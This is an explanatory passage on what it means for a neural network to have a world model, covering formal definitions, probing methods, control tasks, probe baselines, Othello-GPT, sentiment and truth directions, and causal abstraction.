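The result can depend on how we write the state down. Suppose we describe the square by five entries, with a 1 for the current square and a 0 for each of the others. After four moves, no linear function of the moves gives the entry for square 5. The entry is 0 after four stays, and it is still 0 if any one of them is changed to an R. In a linear function, changing a stay to an R would therefore add nothing at any step, so RRRR would also give 0, even though it ends on square 5. But researchers often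 compute a score for each square and pick the square with the highest score. If $p$ is the number from the formula above, the score $kp - k^2/2$ for square $k$ is linear in the moves and is highest when $k = p$. So with this method, the square fails the condition again.

A small change to the rules makes the condition easier to meet. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies a walker that is allowed to move into a wall but stays in place when it does. The order of moves now matters. From square 1, RL ends on square 1, but LR ends on square 2 because the wall blocks the L.

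A linear function can take order into account by giving the same move different weights at different steps. But RR and LL together contain the same moves at the same steps as RL and LR together, so a linear function must give both pairs the same total. The final squares add up to 4 for RR and LL (3 and 1) but to 3 for RL and LR (1 and 2), so no linear function can get all four right.

However, the best linear approximation comes close. It gives 2.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 2.25 for RR, LL, RL and LR, and rounding these numbers gives the right square every time. This matters because Li and colleagues intend their equations to hold only approximately in real networks. With eight moves, no linear function gives the right square every time, even after rounding. Starting with RRRR puts the walker on square 5, and starting with LLLL leaves it on square 1. If the next four moves are LLLL, the walker ends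 on square 1 either way, so for rounding to work, swapping one beginning for the other can change the function's value by at most 1. If the next four are LRLR, it ends on square 5 or square 2, so the same swap must change the value by at least 2. But in a linear function, the swap changes the value by the same amount whatever moves follow. If a linear probe could read the square from the activations on such walks, that would be evidence that the network had computed something.

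The network could compute the walker's square without following the walk step by step. Every move after the walker last stood at a wall had its normal effect, so that wall and the later moves determine the square. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that a two-layer transformer can compute the position for rows and walks of any length, although longer walks require wider layers.

Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already give a rough linear model of relations such as the one between a country and its capital, so they regard linear representations of geography in language models as insufficient evidence of a learned world model. They suggest, among other checks, replacing $f_1$ with a random function and seeing whether a probe can still read the state. If it can't, the trained network has probably transformed the input in a nontrivial way.

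### When the task requires the state

A network trained to output the walker's square will obviously have information about the square in its late activations. To exclude this, Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* only if no simple function can recover it from the output. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

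If the output is the set of legal next moves, the original walker passes. Squares 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves, so no function of that set, however complicated, can distinguish them. A real network outputs probabilities, which might differ slightly between these squares, so a researcher would also need to check its actual outputs.

The walker that can bump into walls has the opposite problem, because every move is always allowed and predicting legal moves is trivial. Liu and colleagues trained their transformers to output the state after every move, so a model of the state was not emergent. In a version that could meet both conditions, moves into walls would leave the walker in place, and the network would predict which moves would change its square. The square would then be missing from the output and hard to read from the input.

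### When the output depends on the state

The definition so far doesn't require the network to use its world model. For example, on legal walks, a linear function can recover the square from the simpler network's earliest activations, even though that network never uses the square.

A world model is *causally complete* if the simplified state determines the whole output. In symbols, there must be a function $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ such that

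$$\varphi_2(g(z)) = f_2(z).$$

For the walker, $\varphi_2$ would list the legal moves on each square. If we edited the activations so that $g$ gave 3 instead of 5, the network would have to allow R. More than one description can be complete, because the three states "left end", "middle" and "right end" would also determine the legal moves.

Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT. Their weaker condition applies to only one aspect of the output, given by a function $h: Y \to A$. The world model is *causal* if the state determines that aspect, so that $\varphi_2(g(z)) = h(f_2(z))$, where $\varphi_2$ now maps to $A$. The aspect must also vary between inputs, since any model would trivially determine an aspect that never changes.

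Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for some subset $W'$ of the possible worlds. A network might track the square on walks of up to 100 moves but not on longer ones. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. Anyone predicting behaviour from a local model must also find out where it stops working, and the definition offers no method for that.

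### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues' main example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). In that paper, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units solely to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

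Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, $\alpha$ is the process of writing and collecting reviews, and $\varphi_1$ is a person labelling a review as positive or negative. The function $g$ reads one unit. The model of sentiment is emergent, because a single next character carries almost no information about a reviewer's opinion. It is also causal. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated reviews with the corresponding tone, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. It is not causally complete, because sentiment alone rarely determines the next character.

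Whether it is learned is less clear. A classifier based on short sequences of words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, only slightly below the single unit. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using common phrases scored 95.64%, while one using the whole network scored 95.22%. The network adds a lot toward extracting sentiment if the starting point is a string of bytes, but much less if it is counts of phrases.

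The name "sentiment neuron" also implies more than the experiments support, since other units carry information about sentiment too. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest trained classifiers without the unit and found that accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on four datasets. On one of them, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. This doesn't contradict the causal evidence, because they removed the unit from the inputs of a separate classifier, not from the network while it was generating text.

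In another of their experiments, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of short film reviews reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on the network's final activations from about 92% to 52%. Averaging the activations over the whole text largely prevented this drop. The final activations may therefore reflect the tone of the last few words more than the writer's opinion. The two usually agree, but they differ when a review ends with a sarcastic "Wonderful".

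Later work found something similar in transformers, but as a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of many units) rather than a single neuron. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, removed this direction while a model classified film reviews, and accuracy dropped from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, which suggests the model stores a summary of the sentiment there.

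### Other meanings of "world model"

Li and colleagues' definition concerns what is inside a network at one moment. Other researchers use the term in at least three other senses, and a network can have a world model in one sense but not another.

A behavioural standard looks only at outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A network recovers such a world if, after any sequence $s$, the continuations it can generate are exactly those that the rules allow from the true state $q(s)$:

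$$L^{m}(s) = L^{W}(q(s)).$$

Getting every next token right on every sequence is enough to satisfy this, but getting nearly all of them right is surprisingly weak evidence of it. They describe a variant of Connect 4 on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is valid in more than 99% of states. Longer continuations are a better test because they can distinguish states that allow the same next moves. The walker can make any single move from square 2 or square 3, but LL is legal only from square 3.

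A system can behave correctly without an internal model of its domain, or represent the domain internally and still make mistakes. Li and colleagues see no point in saying that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts boards perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes and reconstructed a street map of Manhattan from the routes that the networks generated. The map contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of one of these networks, which had trained on random walks through the city. At the best layer, they could still identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

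A learning standard concerns how the network generalizes after a little further training. In their 2025 work on the walker, Vafa and colleagues require the network to extrapolate from a small new task based on the state, so that it makes the same predictions for walks ending on the same square. A readable representation of the square does not guarantee that the network will learn this way.

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a simulator. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on the term and proposes a definition based on how the states of the physical world change. Such a model should predict the next state from the present state and an action, written $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A simulator of the walker could predict that the move L leads from square 3 to square 2.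 Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work, so a network could meet all their conditions without being able to plan.

Some research on the insides of networks also requires a world model to represent how the world changes. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the prevailing idea of a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) requires the internal state to evolve roughly as the hidden state of the world does. Beckmann and colleagues partly tested this in the taxi network. They inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested. This is good evidence that the network represents many of the connections between intersections,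 but following one street at a time is much less than simulating a whole trip in advance.

### From correspondence to representation

Philosophers also debate when a pattern inside a system represents something outside it. One popular answer begins with *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. On a street map, for example, points that are close together stand for places that are close together in the city. For the walker, the pattern for square 2 should be related to the patterns for squares 1 and 3 in a way that reflects the squares' order. A probe that only sorts walks into five categories would not reveal that order.

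Structural correspondence by itself is too easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their colours might be matched in some way to relations in the world. But nothing in the brain responds to the colours, so the colours represent nothing. To represent the world, a system must *exploit* the correspondence, and Williams divides exploitation into two requirements. *Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the internal relations, much as the causal condition of Li and colleagues requires the output to depend on the state. *Success relevance* means that the system does its task well because those relations match the world.

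Li and colleagues have no separate condition for success relevance, which can be hard to establish. Language models have similar activations for words that name similar colours. This similarity might reflect how the colours look, or only how people use the words, which also mirrors how the colours look. To decide which correspondence explains the model's success, we need to know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital, though it has correctly predicted what people would write. Williams uses the model's training to determine what counts as success. Next-token prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true, while later training on people's judgements may give the model a different task.

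Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that a representation should be capable of being wrong. They discuss a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects the model's output, and the model is also clearly misapplying the concept. The possibility of error helps explain behaviour. For example, if a network's activations represent the walker as being on square 4 when it is on square 5, we can explain an illegal R as a mistake about where the walker is.

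Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi network's encoded intersections and streets provide structural correspondence. To test exploitation, they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination and checked whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one situation for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Nearly every representation can therefore affect the route, but a single success per intersection is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

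### Who chooses the state

To run any of these tests, someone must first specify which state to look for. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts two views of what a world model should represent. On the realist view, a good model approximates a reality that is the same for everyone, so powerful networks should converge on similar representations. On the pragmatist view, a good model captures the differences that matter for the system's goals, so a hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but not where every particle is.

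The taxi network fits parts of both views. It distinguishes individual intersections, as a city map does. Beckmann and colleagues also sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves were legal there. For 91% of intersections, the activation pattern was more similar to its own group's average than to any other group's. The activation patterns therefore reflect both which intersection the taxi is at and which moves are legal there.

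*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that nothing in a system determines which details its representation may correctly leave out, and that only people can decide this. This is only partly true of a trained network, because training penalises some omissions. A network that merges squares 2 and 3 can still list the legal next moves, but it will make mistakes if it has to judge pairs of moves. Still, people chose the training task, and whether the merger matters to someone who wants to know where the walker is depends on that person's purpose.

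$\varphi_1$ is easy to state for the walker, because the rules define the squares. For reviews or photographs, nobody can write down the world mathematically. Li and colleagues suggest that $\varphi_1$ could then be any *human-interpretable* function, meaning one that a person can reasonably understand and describe. They admit this is vague, since nobody can list all such functions, and properties such as "socially toxic" are hard to define formally.

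"Human-interpretable" doesn't work as a formal condition, because two people can disagree about whether a function meets it and the definition doesn't determine who is right. A researcher can still use it as an experimental condition by writing instructions for labellers, measuring how often they agree, and fixing the labels before looking at the network. Other researchers can then check the claim that the activations predict those labels. Fixing the labels in advance also prevents the researcher from finding a pattern first and then inventing a name for it.

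The condition also limits what we can conclude from a failed search. A transformer using the two-layer method of Liu and colleagues might compute how long ago the walker last touched a wall and only later combine this with the recent moves. A researcher who looked for the walker's square partway through that computation might not find it, even though the network was using an accurate description of the walk that the researcher had not thought of.

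## Reading a world state from activations

The definition of a world model requires a simple function $g$ that turns activations into states, and researchers usually find one by training a probe. They run the network on many inputs whose states they know, save the activations at one layer, and fit a predictor from the activations to the states. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. If a state has three possible values, a linear probe computes

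$$p(z) = \text{softmax}(Wz),$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $W$ gives each value a score, and softmax converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A nonlinear probe puts a small hidden layer between the activations and the scores.

If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the state in a form that such a probe can extract. But as the walker showed, the network may not use the state, and may not even have computed it. The probe itself may also have learned to compute the state.

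### Control tasks

A probe may be meant to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that it could get "walk" right just by memorising that this word goes with the label "verb". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and trains a second probe on these made-up labels. The language model cannot have learned them, so the probe must. The probe's *selectivity* is

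$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

Linear probes turned out to be more selective than nonlinear ones that were about equally accurate, which is one reason why researchers prefer them.

Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, whereas part-of-speech tagging depends on context because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network instead of a trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. If a network's activations identify each word clearly, a probe can memorise random labels more easily, which lowers the network's selectivity.

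A control works better when it targets a particular shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success on a task. Some positions in the reasoning had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It compared the two kinds of probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

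### Othello from a list of moves

The best-known search for a world model uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

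Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as A4, and the network had no information about the rules, the shape of the board or the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with all four openings, this copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

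They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but it stayed above 25% on the untrained one, so much of their accuracy must come from what the network learned in training.

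To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. Relative to the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

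The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence, because the network could not have learned what to predict for those boards from move sequences that led to them.

The same edits can also be used to attribute a prediction to squares rather than moves. A square's score is how much a move's probability drops when the researcher changes that square's disc in the activations. For the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal scored high. For a copy trained on championship games, many other squares also scored high, which might be expected if it had learned something about good play. Attributing the prediction to individual moves could not have shown this directly, because a move's legality depends on the position that the earlier moves produced together.

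### Mine and theirs

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75% for black and white.

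A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $r$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is theirs, and let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = r \times s.$$

No linear function of $r$ and $s$ equals this product. The product's values at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to 2, and those at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ add up to −2, but a linear function would give both pairs the same sum. For the same reason, no linear function could give the exact square of the walker who bumps into walls. A nonlinear probe can multiply $r$ and $s$. If we looked only at positions where Black is about to move, $c$ would equal $r$, and a linear probe for colour would work.

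Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each once discs are labeled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, the obvious labels for someone watching a game. In their physics example, a network that computed gravity might store the square of the distance between two objects, since Newton's formula uses the square. Someone who looked for the distance itself would find it encoded nonlinearly.

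The new labels also made editing easier. To change a disc from theirs to mine, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the relative board even from a network with one layer.

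### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would. It has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

Occupied squares are easy to identify because their tokens have already appeared in the list, and the network's first attention heads pass this information along. A probe placed directly after these heads separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns a disc is harder. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. This is reasonable because the player who just moved to A4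 may have captured discs along that row. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to outweigh it.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting decision trees to the network's neurons. Each tree predicted a neuron's activation from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. For each square outside the centre, they then disabled the neurons that, according to the trees, detected one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The rules therefore have the effects that the trees predict, but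 the network usually has other ways to get the right answer.

The network may have a way to predict legal moves without computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe could read every square correctly, and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the predicted moves often became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler clues may be enough. However, editing the network's internal board in these positions still changed its predictions, so the network was still using it.

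This is all consistent with the definition of a world model, which allows any method of computing the state. But the method affects what we can predict. A network that applied the rules of Othello step by step would be right about every board. A network that uses a collection of local rules can be right about nearly all of them and still fail when an unusual position triggers the wrong combination of rules.

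### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games. In one variant of Othello, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the tokens, so that A4 might stand for a different square.

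The networks did not keep a separate board for each game. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game with a probe trained on the other nearly as well as with the game's own probe. The probes' directions for the scrambled game were close to a rotation of those for ordinary Othello. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.03 before rotation, and 0.98 after one set was rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. Fitting a rotation makes any two sets more similar, but random directions reached only 0.68.

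The same sequence of moves is often legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that changes only the end discs, but leads to different boards, so the network has to estimate which game is in progress. Chawla and colleagues trained probes to read this estimate and compared them with a probe that received only the raw moves. Only the probes on the last four layers did better than the raw-move probe; those on the first four did not. They also made the network favour one game or the other by steering a few components in layers 4 and 5. Among moves that were legal in only one of the two games, ordinary Othello's share of the probability rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards it and fell to 0.01 when they steered away.

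The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result. It allows so many moves that, of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. The same probes were accurate on typical games of the variant. A probe's score therefore applies only to the kind of input it was measured on, even when the rules allow many other kinds.

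### Detecting an illegal move

Activations may also reveal when a move breaks the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) replaced single moves in Othello games with illegal ones and read Othello-GPT's activations at that point. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94.

They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

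$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compares this distance with its usual value at that stage of a legal game. Steps tend to become unusually short from an illegal move onwards. The detector's AUROC was about 0.68, or 0.75 when Cao and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as a combination of learned features. Chance would give 0.5. At a threshold that caught about two thirds of the illegal moves, it also flagged 37% of a set of legal ones, so it is far from a usable alarm.

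The supervised probes had the most trouble with moves onto occupied squares. When a probe had to name the type of violation, its F1 score for this type, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.64 out of a possible 1. Simply checking whether the move's token has already appeared in the input would score 1, and this requires no knowledge of the rules of Othello.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

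Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting this kind of comparison with every probe. Let $T$ be the quantity the probe should read, $I$ the full input, and $O$ some simple information taken from the input. The *floor* is how well $O$ alone can predict $T$, and the *ceiling* is how well $I$ can. For numerical quantities, Garg measures both by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $T$ that a prediction explains:

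$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the result for a probe is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Zero means the probe does no better than the simple information, and 1 means it does as well as possible. For the original five-square walker, counting Rs and Ls gives the exact square. If $O$ includes those counts, the floor is already 1, so no probe could show that the network computed anything more.

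A change in the data can change a probe's ceiling as well as its score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects varied by an unknown amount. When the studies became noisier, the $R^2$ of a probe for that amount dropped from 0.64 to 0.34. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.76 to 0.40, because it is harder to estimate how much the true effects vary from noisier studies. With a floor of 0 in both cases, the probe recovered 84% of the headroom before the change and 85% after it, so the drop in $R^2$ does not show that the network represented the amount less well.

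Garg also calculated floors for several well-known claims about what networks represent. The table gives accuracy for Othello and $R^2$ for places and dates. Where it shows two values, they are for Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black or white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
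| Othello, mine or theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

In Othello, knowing who placed the disc on each square and how long ago, without working out any captures, is enough to get 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white scores below this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks captures. A linear probe for the relative labels, mine and theirs, scores above its baseline, which is almost the same, so its accuracy is evidence. The activations contain the same information in both cases, since either set of labels can be converted into the other by knowing whose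 turn it is, but a linear probe can read the effect of captures only with the relative labels. When Garg gave a linear probe the activations in addition to the disc placements, its accuracy rose by 0.18 for mine and theirs and did not improve for black and white.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy, which would achieve roughly 90% of the possible improvement over the same baseline.

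### Places, truth and users

The claim about places comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that a linear probe could read a place's coordinates from Llama-2's activations as the model processed the place's name. Names also contain clues to location, such as spellings typical of one language. Garg predicted the coordinates using only counts of short letter sequences in each name, with an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world. Adding the activations improved the predictions a lot, so the model does seem to have geographical knowledge that a probe can read. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a number, the activations added almost nothing, and the smaller model's probe was less accurate than the letter counts. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but larger models might equally be better at picking up clues in the names.

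Marks and Tegmark claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true as a direction in their activations. A classifier that saw only the wording did little better than chance on most of their datasets, but it was right 97% to 99% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe's accuracy when trained and tested on one of those number sets is therefore very weak evidence for the claim. Tests across datasets are more informative. The wording classifier and the probes were trained on both sets of number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish translations. The classifier's accuracy was 0.49, about chance, while the probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.97.

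Other probes transferred poorly. With the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements, much worse than guessing. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe had presumably learned something like "the first number is bigger", which holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. The wording classifier failed in the same way and scored 0. The evidence for a general representation of truth is therefore good when probes are trained on statements of opposite kinds, but poor when they are trained on only one kind.

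Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg predicted the same attributes from the wording of the conversations alone, with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the chosen attributes, so the text contained many hints about them. The chatbot may still represent its users, but showing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attributes.

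### What makes a floor fair

The floor depends on what the researcher counts as simple information. For Othello, it is 0.62 if it uses only the square's location and the number of moves played. Adding whether someone played on the square in the last four moves raises it to 0.66, and adding who placed each disc raises it to about 0.80. Including local rules for guessing captures, like those that some neurons implement, would raise it further. Including all the rules of Othello would raise it to 1, leaving no headroom.

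So a fair floor should include everything except the step the network is supposed to have performed. If the claim is that Othello-GPT works out captures, the floor may use every disc placement but no captures. If the claim is that it does more than apply local rules, the floor should include those rules too. Garg recommends choosing this information before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when no single choice is obviously right. The classifier used to compute the floor should also train on the same examples as the probe, so that neither has an unfair advantage.

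Even then, the numbers are approximate. A better classifier might find more clues in the same text and raise the floor. For places and truth, nobody can calculate the ceiling, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the probe's share of the headroom look smaller. The formula also has no sensible meaning when the floor falls far below chance, as it did for the wording classifier on "smaller than" statements.

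### Reading the properties of words

Similar doubts apply to attempts to read word meanings from a model's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLMs Explain't* that one such attempt failed. They trained simple predictors to map embeddings from the language model BERT to lists of properties that people associate with words, such as what an animal eats. They then repeated the procedure with the properties shuffled and reported nearly the same scores.

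Their own figures don't support that conclusion. Across the three datasets, the real properties scored 0.25, 0.18 and 0.74, while the shuffled ones scored 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30. The 0.25 is better than it looks, because the scoring method limits what any predictor can achieve, and even predicting those properties from themselves scored only 0.27. If we treat 0.10 as the floor and 0.27 as the ceiling, the embeddings cover 88% of the distance between them. This is only a rough guide, since shuffling changes what is being predicted, and a true floor would come from predicting the real properties from simpler information.

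In a more damaging test, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the categories in the first dataset, such as "animal" for a dog, with random ones and left the other properties unchanged. The score dropped only from 0.25 to 0.23. A good overall score therefore does not show that the embeddings contain any particular kind of property, including the categories that interested the researchers.

An embedding is a fixed vector that the model looks up for each token, so a probe on embeddings can only reveal what training stored about the word, not what the model computes from a sentence. A suitable baseline would be how well the word's spelling predicts its properties, much as Garg used the spelling of place names to predict their coordinates.

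## Whether the network uses the state, and whether the description is unique

A probe can read the walker's square even from the network that checks only the last four moves and never uses the square. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes as it should.

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's *causal ladder* to sort such questions into three kinds, each needing stronger evidence than the last. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from the activations at some layer, however accurate, shows only that refusal can be read from those activations. Replacing the activations tests whether they affect refusal. The third kind of question concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt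 that it answered.

### Matching a simple model to a network

Researchers addressed the second question when they edited Othello-GPT's internal board and watched its moves change. *Causal abstraction* defines exactly what such an experiment should show. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the simple description of it as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations. In a simple model of the walker, the variables are the moves, the current square and the legal next moves. An *alignment* gives each variable of the simple model its own group of activations and a function that translates their values into a value of that variable. It ignores any activations left over.

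The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects:

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simple model. On the left, we make a change $i$ to the activations, let the network compute the rest, and translate the result with $\tau$. On the right, we make the matching change $\omega(i)$ in the simple model and let it compute the rest. The definition of a world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also required two routes to agree, but only on activations that inputs produce, not on altered ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable, so the alignment has to specify that.

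An arbitrary change to the activations could produce a state that corresponds to nothing in the simple model, so researchers usually perform *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching. They copy the activations that supposedly carry one variable from a run on a *source* input into a run on a *base* input, make the same swap in the simple model, and compare the outputs. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a separate, weaker kind of abstraction for this test, because the test checks only values that the network itself produces.

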